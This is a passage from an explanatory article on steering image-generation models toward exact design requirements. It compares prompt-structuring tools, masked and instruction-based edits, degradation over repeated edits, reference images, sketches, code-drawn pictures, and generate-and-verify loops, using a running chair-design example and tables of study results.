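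Half of the participants had an ordinary prompt box instead. Both groups used DALL-E 3. The DesignWeaver group wrote prompts about twice as long (an average of 48 words compared with 24) and used more than twice as many design terms in each. Six design experts, who didn't know which tool had produced which chair, rated the final designs from 1 to 7:

| Average rating | Prompt box | DesignWeaver |
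|---|---|---|
| Novelty, rated by experts | 3.54 | 4.09 |
| Fit to the client's brief, rated by experts | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Satisfaction with the images, rated by participants | 5.56 | 5.59 |
| Match with expectations, rated by participants | 5.44 | 5.63 |

Only the difference in novelty was significant. The improvement in fit to the brief had a p-value of 0.059, above the usual threshold of 0.05, although the paper's discussion calls it significant. The evidence is even weaker than that p-value suggests, because the analysis counted the six experts' ratings of each chair as separate observations.

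Doubling the number of words therefore led to little or no measurable improvement in fit. Many of the added words probably described properties that have no definite appearance. One participant used the tags "eco-friendly" and "scratch-resistant", then typed that the chair should be 18 inches wide and 16 inches deep. A chair that meets all of these requirements can look the same as one that meets none of them.

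Other requirements could be seen in an image but were hard to get. One participant's early images had the curved back the client wanted, but after more changes the chairs had straight backs. Another participant kept getting tan and white when they wanted other colours. Five of the 27 people who used DesignWeaver said too many tags made the process confusing. Tao and colleagues suspect that the tool raised expectations beyond what DALL-E 3 could deliver, which would explain why better prompts didn't make people more satisfied. Newer models follow long prompts more closely, so the same tool might do better today.

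### What professionals gain and lose

Kikuchi and Ogawa (2026), in *Brief2Design*, interviewed six graphic designers who work from clients' requests and have 10 to 28 years of experience. When a request is vague, these designers ask the client, compare it with past projects or rely on their own judgement. They separate what the client has fixed from what they can decide themselves, and only then try out fonts, pictures and layouts. They often combine parts of several versions.

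Brief2Design follows the same order. It sorts the request into eight categories, including audience, tone and restrictions, and suggests entries for any left empty. It then suggests wording and shows separate previews of objects, backgrounds, lettering styles and layouts. The designer picks some of each, and a language model combines them into one prompt for GPT-Image-1.

Twelve designers used the tool and an ordinary chat system with the same image model. In each 15-minute task, they had to produce two different proposals for a client. Kikuchi and Ogawa used some tasks with tight requirements and others that left more freedom:

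| Result | Chat | Brief2Design |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted both images, tight tasks | 92% | 67% |
| Submitted both images, freer tasks | 92% | 75% |
| Minutes per image, tight tasks | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Minutes per image, freer tasks | 2.2 | 3.1 |

People spent the extra time partly on planning and partly on waiting, since the final image alone took 60 to 90 seconds. Some found the submission form confusing, and one submitted nothing because of it, so the completion rates may exaggerate the tool's disadvantage. Faster image models would shorten the wait.

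The designers rated the way the tool organised the request 4.2 out of 5, but gave only 3.2 to the step that combined the chosen parts. Prompts from the tool varied more than those from the chat system in at least some comparisons, but the images showed no significant difference in variety. Kikuchi and Ogawa argue that their measure of visual similarity may miss changes in layout. The image model may also have drawn similar pictures from different prompts.

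The designers' comments partly support the second explanation. One said that objects in the final image had a completely different atmosphere from the previews, and another said that the image did not reproduce the chosen font accurately. The tool passes each choice to the image model as text, so the model has to draw the part again from its description. For example, a furniture designer could approve a preview of a brass foot and still get a chair with a different foot.

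## What do people use when text is not enough?

A designer who has approved a preview of a brass foot doesn't have to turn it back into words. They can give the image model the preview itself, mark the spot where the foot belongs, or paste it in by hand. Each of the available controls suits some of the chair's requirements better than others:

| Control | What the designer supplies | What it suits | Main cost |
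|---|---|---|---|
| Local edit | A picture, with a marked area or an instruction | An extra armrest, wooden feet, the wrong blue | Unwanted changes elsewhere |
| Reference image | A photograph or an approved picture | Fabric, piping, the style of the feet | The model may copy other things from the picture |
| Sketch or layout | Lines or boxes | Legs, slats, the side of the armrest | The result may keep the sketch's mistakes |
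| Code | Only the prompt | Counts, positions, exact colours, lettering | A plainer picture |
| Checking and redoing | A list of requirements | Anything the model sometimes gets right | Repeated attempts and a reliable checker |
| Design software | Manual work | Lettering, colour, small repairs | Skill and time |

### Local edits

A local edit regenerates one part of an image and should leave the rest as it was. One way to do this is masking. The designer paints over the part to replace and types what should be there. A diffusion model then runs as usual, except that the program restores the original outside the painted area after every step:

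$$x_{t-1} \leftarrow m \odot x^{\text{new}}_{t-1} + (1-m)\odot x^{\text{orig}}_{t-1}$$

The mask $m$ is 1 inside the painted area and 0 outside it, and $\odot$ multiplies the grids cell by cell. $x^{\text{new}}$ is the model's result for the step, and $x^{\text{orig}}$ is the original picture with that step's level of noise added. The network receives both parts together, so it can match the new part to the surrounding grain and light.

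Masking works well for removing the second armrest. The designer can paint over the armrest and its shadow and type "plain wall and wooden floor". That is safer than typing "no armrest", since image models often draw what a prompt rules out. The designer can remove the fourth leg the same way. The sixth slat is harder to fix because deleting it leaves a gap. To space five slats evenly, the designer has to mask the whole back, so the model once again has to draw the correct number of slats.

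In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the mask can only follow the latent's eight-by-eight-pixel blocks. Decoding can also slightly alter the area outside the mask, unless the software pastes the original pixels back at the end.

In the other common method, which needs no mask, the designer types an instruction such as "remove the armrest on the right", and the model generates a complete new picture from the instruction and the whole original. The model was trained on pairs of pictures showing a scene before and after an edit, so it has learned to copy whatever the instruction doesn't mention, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that it will. It can remove the armrest's shadow without being asked, but it can also change the cushion by mistake.

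*Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 58 editing systems on 1,000 tasks, such as showing how a scene will look later or solving a puzzle in the picture. An edit counted as correct only if it got full marks for carrying out the instruction, preserving everything else and looking plausible. The best system, GPT-Image-2.5, got 56.6 per cent of the edits correct. The leading models mostly preserved the picture well but lost marks on working out what to change. Removing an armrest from the chair takes little working out, so they would probably do better on that edit.

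GPT-Image-2.5 scored 39.0 per cent on tasks with three to five edits in a row. Those tasks also mix several kinds of reasoning, so repeated editing may not be the only reason for the lower score.

### Damage from repeated edits

Suppose the designer corrects the armrest, then the feet, then the shade of blue. Each edit starts from the result of the one before. If $G$ is the editing model and $e_k$ the instruction for edit $k$, then

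$$I_k = G(I_{k-1}, e_k)$$

and any error in $I_{k-1}$ becomes part of the next starting picture. If each edit had a 5 per cent chance of spoiling something that was already right, five edits would leave everything else intact only 77 per cent of the time.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (Zhao, Zhuo and Elhoseiny, 2026) isolated this damage by repeatedly telling models to "Make everything unchanged". The pictures changed measurably at every turn. Ordinary edits could produce coloured noise, broken shapes or a changed face after only a few turns. The researchers think this happens because the models learn to edit clean pictures but have to edit their own slightly faulty output in a long session.

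*ACEdit* (Dorfman, Goren et al., 2026) shows a similar decline in FLUX.2 Klein over 15 turns. Only five turns contained a request for a change, and the other ten were instructions to keep the image as it was. By the end, the colours had shifted strongly and an animal's soft fur had turned into harsh lines. On the chair, the oak grain and the cushion's weave would be most at risk.

*MTEdit* (2026) compared models over eight successive edits and found that picture quality declined steadily for most of them, including closed models, with visible faults in the sky by the eighth turn. Several open models also changed the content of the picture well beyond the instructions.

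The change can be easy to miss because the picture may still look good. *Agent Banana* (2026) describes sessions in which every picture looked realistic, even though areas that were supposed to stay the same gradually took on the textures the generator tends to produce. One pixel-based measure of background preservation even improved from turn to turn. A designer who doesn't compare the latest picture with the first could end up with a chair in a different oak without noticing.

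Dorfman and colleagues reduced the damage by training their model further on sequences of ten edits, with the model working from its own output each time. A second model supplied the corrections, always using the clean original and all the instructions so far. The training took about 4.4 hours on a single Nvidia B200 chip, and afterwards the pictures degraded much less over long sessions.

Designers can use the same idea without training anything. They can return to the first picture and ask for all five changes at once, instead of making a fifth edit to the fourth result. That avoids the accumulated damage, but the model has to meet more requirements in a single step. For small edits, software can also restore every pixel that barely changed. As Zhao and colleagues point out, this doesn't work for a change of lighting or style, where nearly every pixel should change.

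### When to edit the whole and when to edit a part

*Prompting for products* studied how people combine whole-picture prompts with local edits. Fifteen people, most of them new to image generators, had half an hour to design a bicycle that was feasible, novel and attractive. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 through Leonardo.AI, a website that offers both ways of working. Ten online raters then scored the 18 finished designs on those three goals.

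The participants spent about 62 per cent of their time on local edits. Once they had started these, they returned to prompting for the whole picture only to begin a new design. Their prompts averaged 13.4 words for whole pictures and 3.9 for local edits. Neither the split of time nor prompt length was related to the ratings.

The goals people mentioned in their prompts mattered more. The study recommends covering several criteria at once when generating whole pictures, especially feasibility and novelty, and then focusing only on appearance during local edits. For the chair, an early prompt might ask for an unusual back that a small workshop could still build, and a later edit might ask only for a more graceful curve in the top rail.

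The evidence for the second half of that advice is thin. Among the local edits, the only significant result was that people who wrote more prompts about looks got higher ratings for feasibility. That doesn't show that one criterion works better than several. The study also had 15 participants and didn't assign them to strategies, so its results are only correlations. The raters judged general qualities rather than exact requirements, so a designer who needs five slats can't tell from these results whether to ask for them early or late.

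### Reference images

A photograph can show the cushion fabric, the piping or the brass foot more fully than a short description can. In many newer transformer models, the program converts the photograph into image tokens and places them in the same sequence as the prompt and the unfinished picture. Attention then lets the model use the photographed fabric when generating the cushion, in much the same way as it uses the word "blue".

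The designer still needs words to explain what the photograph is for. If it shows a sofa in the right fabric, the model may also copy the sofa's rounded arms. Cropping the photograph to the fabric removes that risk. A reference image also doesn't specify how many parts to draw, since a close-up of one slat doesn't show how many the chair should have.

Sometimes the designer has no photograph, for instance because the brass foot belongs to a range released last week. Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild*, studied agents that search the web for one. An agent is a program in which a language model plans its own steps and uses tools. The researchers wrote 500 prompts about things in the news in July 2026, such as new products and sports kits. They kept only subjects for which at least half of the image search results were wrong, often showing last year's version.

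Agents built on the newest general models found a correct reference for at most 51.5 per cent of the prompts. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, Ranger-8B, to work in three steps. It reads about the object to identify its distinguishing features, compares candidate photographs with those facts and with each other, and crops the chosen photograph to show only the object. Ranger-8B found a correct reference for 67.2 per cent of the prompts.

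Better references led to better pictures. Nano Banana Pro scored 26.1 out of 100 with the prompts alone and 58.9 with Ranger-8B's references and revised prompts. An AI judge gave both scores, based mainly on how closely the object matched the real one. Ranger-8B was trained on prompts that the same procedure produced from earlier news, so part of its lead over the other agents may come from familiarity with such tasks. For the chair, such an agent could find a picture of the right foot, but the image model would still have to put that foot on three legs.

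### Sketches and layouts

A rough sketch can show three legs, five slats and one armrest without any number words. The simplest way to use it is to start the denoising process partway through. The program mixes the sketch with noise, as is done with images in training, and the model denoises it from there.

The choice of $\bar{\alpha}_t$, which sets the proportions of the mixture, decides which parts of the sketch survive. The earlier example, in which the pattern of legs had 100 times the power of the noise, gives these signal-to-noise ratios:

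| Part of the sketch | Start at $\bar{\alpha}_t = 0.1$ | Start at $\bar{\alpha}_t = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Legs | 11 | 100 |
| Slats | 0.4 | 4 |
| Piping | 0.02 | 0.16 |

A ratio well above 1 means the pattern stands out from the noise. Starting at 0.1 preserves the legs, but the model may change the slats. Starting at 0.5 preserves the slats too, but also the sketch's flat colours and any crooked lines. The figures are based on the assumption that the sketch has the same mix of frequencies as a photograph. A line drawing has more fine detail, so its slats might survive slightly more noise.

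In Yue and Vance's counting experiment, a noisy grid of objects worked far better than a number in the prompt, which suggests that visual input can help a lot with counts.

Another method keeps the random start and adds a second network that reads the sketch. ControlNet, a widely used add-on for Stable Diffusion, works this way. If $h$ is the main network's activity at some layer and $c$ the sketch, the add-on changes it to

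$$h' = h + s\,g(c)$$

where $g(c)$ is the second network's output and $s$ sets its strength. The sketch can then guide every step without passing on its colours. Developers train the second network on pairs of pictures and outlines while leaving the main network fixed. If the strength is too high, the chair inherits every wobble in the drawing, and if it is too low, the model may go back to four legs.

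Some tools that accept sketches never pass them to the image model. In *SketchConcept*, the user draws on a tablet and describes the idea aloud. GPT-4V, a model that can read images, turns the drawing and the speech into a written description, and DALL-E 3 works only from that text. One of the ten students who tested it drew a toy gun with its magazine on the left and got one with the magazine underneath. Another found that a toy gun kept turning into a cannon. An armrest drawn on the left could move in the same way, because GPT-4V has to put its position back into words.

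The tool's local edits were more successful. It divides a generated picture into parts, lists options for each part and has DALL-E 2 redraw only the part that changes. One student called this the best feature because it avoided "having to regenerate the entire image". For the tool to recognise the parts, the researchers had to collect and label 600 pictures of cars, toy guns and robot dogs. A version for chairs would need its own labelled pictures, with legs, slats and armrests marked separately.

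A layout replaces the drawing with boxes. The designer places a box where each leg should go, and the system passes the coordinates to the model, either as text or through a separate input. This works only if the training captions included boxes, as in ByteDance's study of structured descriptions. A box sets a leg's position and rough size, but not its shape. Thin overlapping parts, such as slats, are awkward to box.

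Companies that make closed products also advertise this kind of finer control. OpenAI, for example, presents the Sunburst version of GPT-Image-2.6 as the one for detail and precise edits. This is the company's own description, and it doesn't include how often an edit leaves the other seven requirements unchanged.

### Drawing by code

A language model that can program can make a picture by writing code, without an image model. Hu and colleagues gave the GenOlympiad prompts to two OpenAI language models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and told them to write a web page that draws each scene. A browser ran the code, and a screenshot of the page served as the picture. The models could search the web for facts first, but the page could not load photographs or fonts.

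GPT-6 Astra achieved a strict score of 40.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 37.5. The best image model, Nano Banana Pro, scored 23.9.

Code can guarantee a count because the number is an instruction that the computer carries out exactly. Suppose the back of the chair is 400 pixels wide and starts 300 pixels from the left, and each slat is 40 pixels wide. Five slats leave six equal gaps of

$$g = \frac{400 - 5 \times 40}{6} \approx 33.3$$

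and the left edge of slat $i$ is at

$$x_i = 300 + g + i\,(40 + g), \qquad i = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4$$

A loop that runs five times draws five slats in those positions every time, whereas the word "five" only makes an image model more likely to produce some pictures than others. Code can also set the cushion to an exact blue and write "No. 7" in an ordinary font, so the letters can't come out garbled. If the designer then wants six slats, changing one number leaves the rest of the chair as it was.

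The guarantee covers what the program draws, but a viewer may not see all of it, as when a chair's leg is hidden behind the seat. The program may also put the armrest on the wrong side. GPT-6 Astra scored 40.8 on GenOlympiad's quantity and precision tasks, so more than half of its pictures still failed.

Much of the advantage also comes from reasoning rather than from code. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol in two roles, as a rewriter of prompts for GPT-Image-2.5 and as the author of the code, which allows a fairly direct comparison of strict scores:

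| Ability | Rewrites the prompt for GPT-Image-2.5 | Draws by code |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 12.5 | 28.2 |
| Symbolic systems | 30.4 | 42.3 |
| World knowledge | 17.8 | 26.0 |
| Quantity and precision | 24.3 | 31.6 |
| Text fidelity | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| Latent computation | 55.8 | 53.3 |
| All nine abilities | 33.0 | 37.5 |

Code helped most with geometry and diagrams, where a small error in position spoils the result. It made little difference when the hard part was working out what to draw. Web search may account for some of the gain in world knowledge.

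The code-drawn pictures were less attractive. An AI judge gave both language models' pictures 4.61 out of 10 for looks, compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5 and 5.08 for Nano Banana Pro. Another image model, Seedream 5.0 Pro, scored 4.62. Oak grain and soft fabric are hard to build from lines and gradients, so a code-drawn chair would probably look like an illustration. An illustration may be enough for a workshop but not for a catalogue. The designer could also give the code drawing to an image model as a sketch, which would make the chair look more realistic but might add a sixth slat.

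### Generate, check and redo

If a model sometimes gets the whole chair right, the designer can keep generating until it does. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, this takes $1/p$ attempts on average. A model that meets each of the eight requirements 90 per cent of the time gets the whole chair right 43 per cent of the time, so the average is about 2.3 attempts.

Keeping the near misses helps as well. Under the same assumptions, another 38 per cent of the pictures miss exactly one requirement:

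$$8 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^7 \approx 0.38$$

About four pictures in five are therefore either right or one successful local edit away from it.

The average can mislead, though. A model that got half of all briefs right 86 per cent of the time and always failed the other half would also have a success rate of 43 per cent, but a designer with one of the failing briefs would never get a correct picture. Real failures seem to cluster in particular prompts, as in GPT-Image-2.5's two runs on GenOlympiad. If ten pictures in a row have two armrests, the designer should probably switch to another control.

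Agents can do the looking. *RS-Gen* (2026), for example, describes a loop of generating, verifying and correcting that continues until a vision model finds that the picture matches the request. The result then depends on that model's judgement. If $p$ is the share of pictures that are right, $s$ the chance that the checker accepts a right one and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one, then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

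The table compares an invented careless checker with the judge that Hu and colleagues built. Their judge passed 174 of the 187 answers that people had passed, and only 4 of the 178 that people had failed:

| Checker | $s$ | $f$ | Accepted pictures that are right, if $p$ = 43% | Accepted pictures that are right, if $p$ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 90% | 20% | 77% | 33% |
| Hu and colleagues' judge | 93% | 2% | 97% | 82% |

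On a hard brief, two in three of the chairs accepted by the less accurate checker would be wrong. The better checker takes a lot of computation because it processes each picture about 60 times on average. Its rates are also for single questions, and checking a chair takes eight correct answers. Any checker will miss the extra leg if it shares the image model's bias toward four-legged chairs and doesn't count the legs.

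Yang and colleagues measured what checking adds in an agent of their own. They started with an open editing model, FLUX.2 Klein 9B, and added one part at a time. A planner works out what the result should look like and writes explicit instructions. Drawing tools make exact changes by program. A verifier then accepts the picture, requests a repair or sends the task back to the planner. These are the percentages of tasks that each version got right:

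| Version | Logic tasks | Several edits in a row | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing model alone | 0.5 | 2.0 | 12.9 |
| With planner | 14.0 | 13.0 | 40.5 |
| With planner and tools | 32.0 | 12.0 | 42.6 |
| With planner, tools and verifier | 39.0 | 28.0 | 48.0 |

Most of the gain came from planning rather than checking. The verifier added 5.4 points overall but more than doubled the score on sequences of edits, probably because it caught errors before later edits could build on them. It allowed at most two repairs and one new plan, so even a few retries helped.

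The verifier's contribution may be smaller than it looks, because Gemini 3 Flash was both the verifier and the source of two of the three marks that decided whether an edit was correct. An error that the model tends to miss would pass both checks. A human check of the finished edits would show how much of the gain is real.

Checking also gets harder when requirements affect each other. *ImageRSI* (2026) reports that facts, lettering, positions and physics are still difficult to satisfy together when they interact. A three-legged chair needs its legs in a stable arrangement, and moving one to make it visible may leave the seat without support. A checker that checks eight details separately could pass a chair that would fall over.

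### Finishing by hand

With ordinary design software, the designer doesn't have to steer a model at all. They can type "No. 7" in a real font and bend it to the curve of the rail, recolour the cushion to an exact value, erase the spare armrest or copy one good slat five times. The professionals who tried reComposer already worked this way, using generators for early ideas and doing the rest themselves.

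Manual edits leave the rest of the image unchanged. Yang and colleagues' drawing tools also keep every pixel outside the edit identical, using 12 fixed operations such as replacing text, recolouring an area or moving part of the picture. The tools more than doubled the score on logic tasks, which include grids, charts and puzzles. But on spatial tasks, which mostly use natural images, the score fell from 48.0 to 37.5. The researchers suspect that these edits left unnatural marks or were slightly misplaced.

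Edits to the chair probably divide the same way. Flat changes such as colour and lettering are quick, but a repaired leg needs the right perspective, grain, reflection and shadow. Some shortcuts have side effects. Flipping the picture moves a single armrest from right to left in a second, but also reverses the carved number.

An instruction-based edit redraws the whole picture, including anything the designer has already corrected by hand, so designers should fix the lettering and exact colours last.
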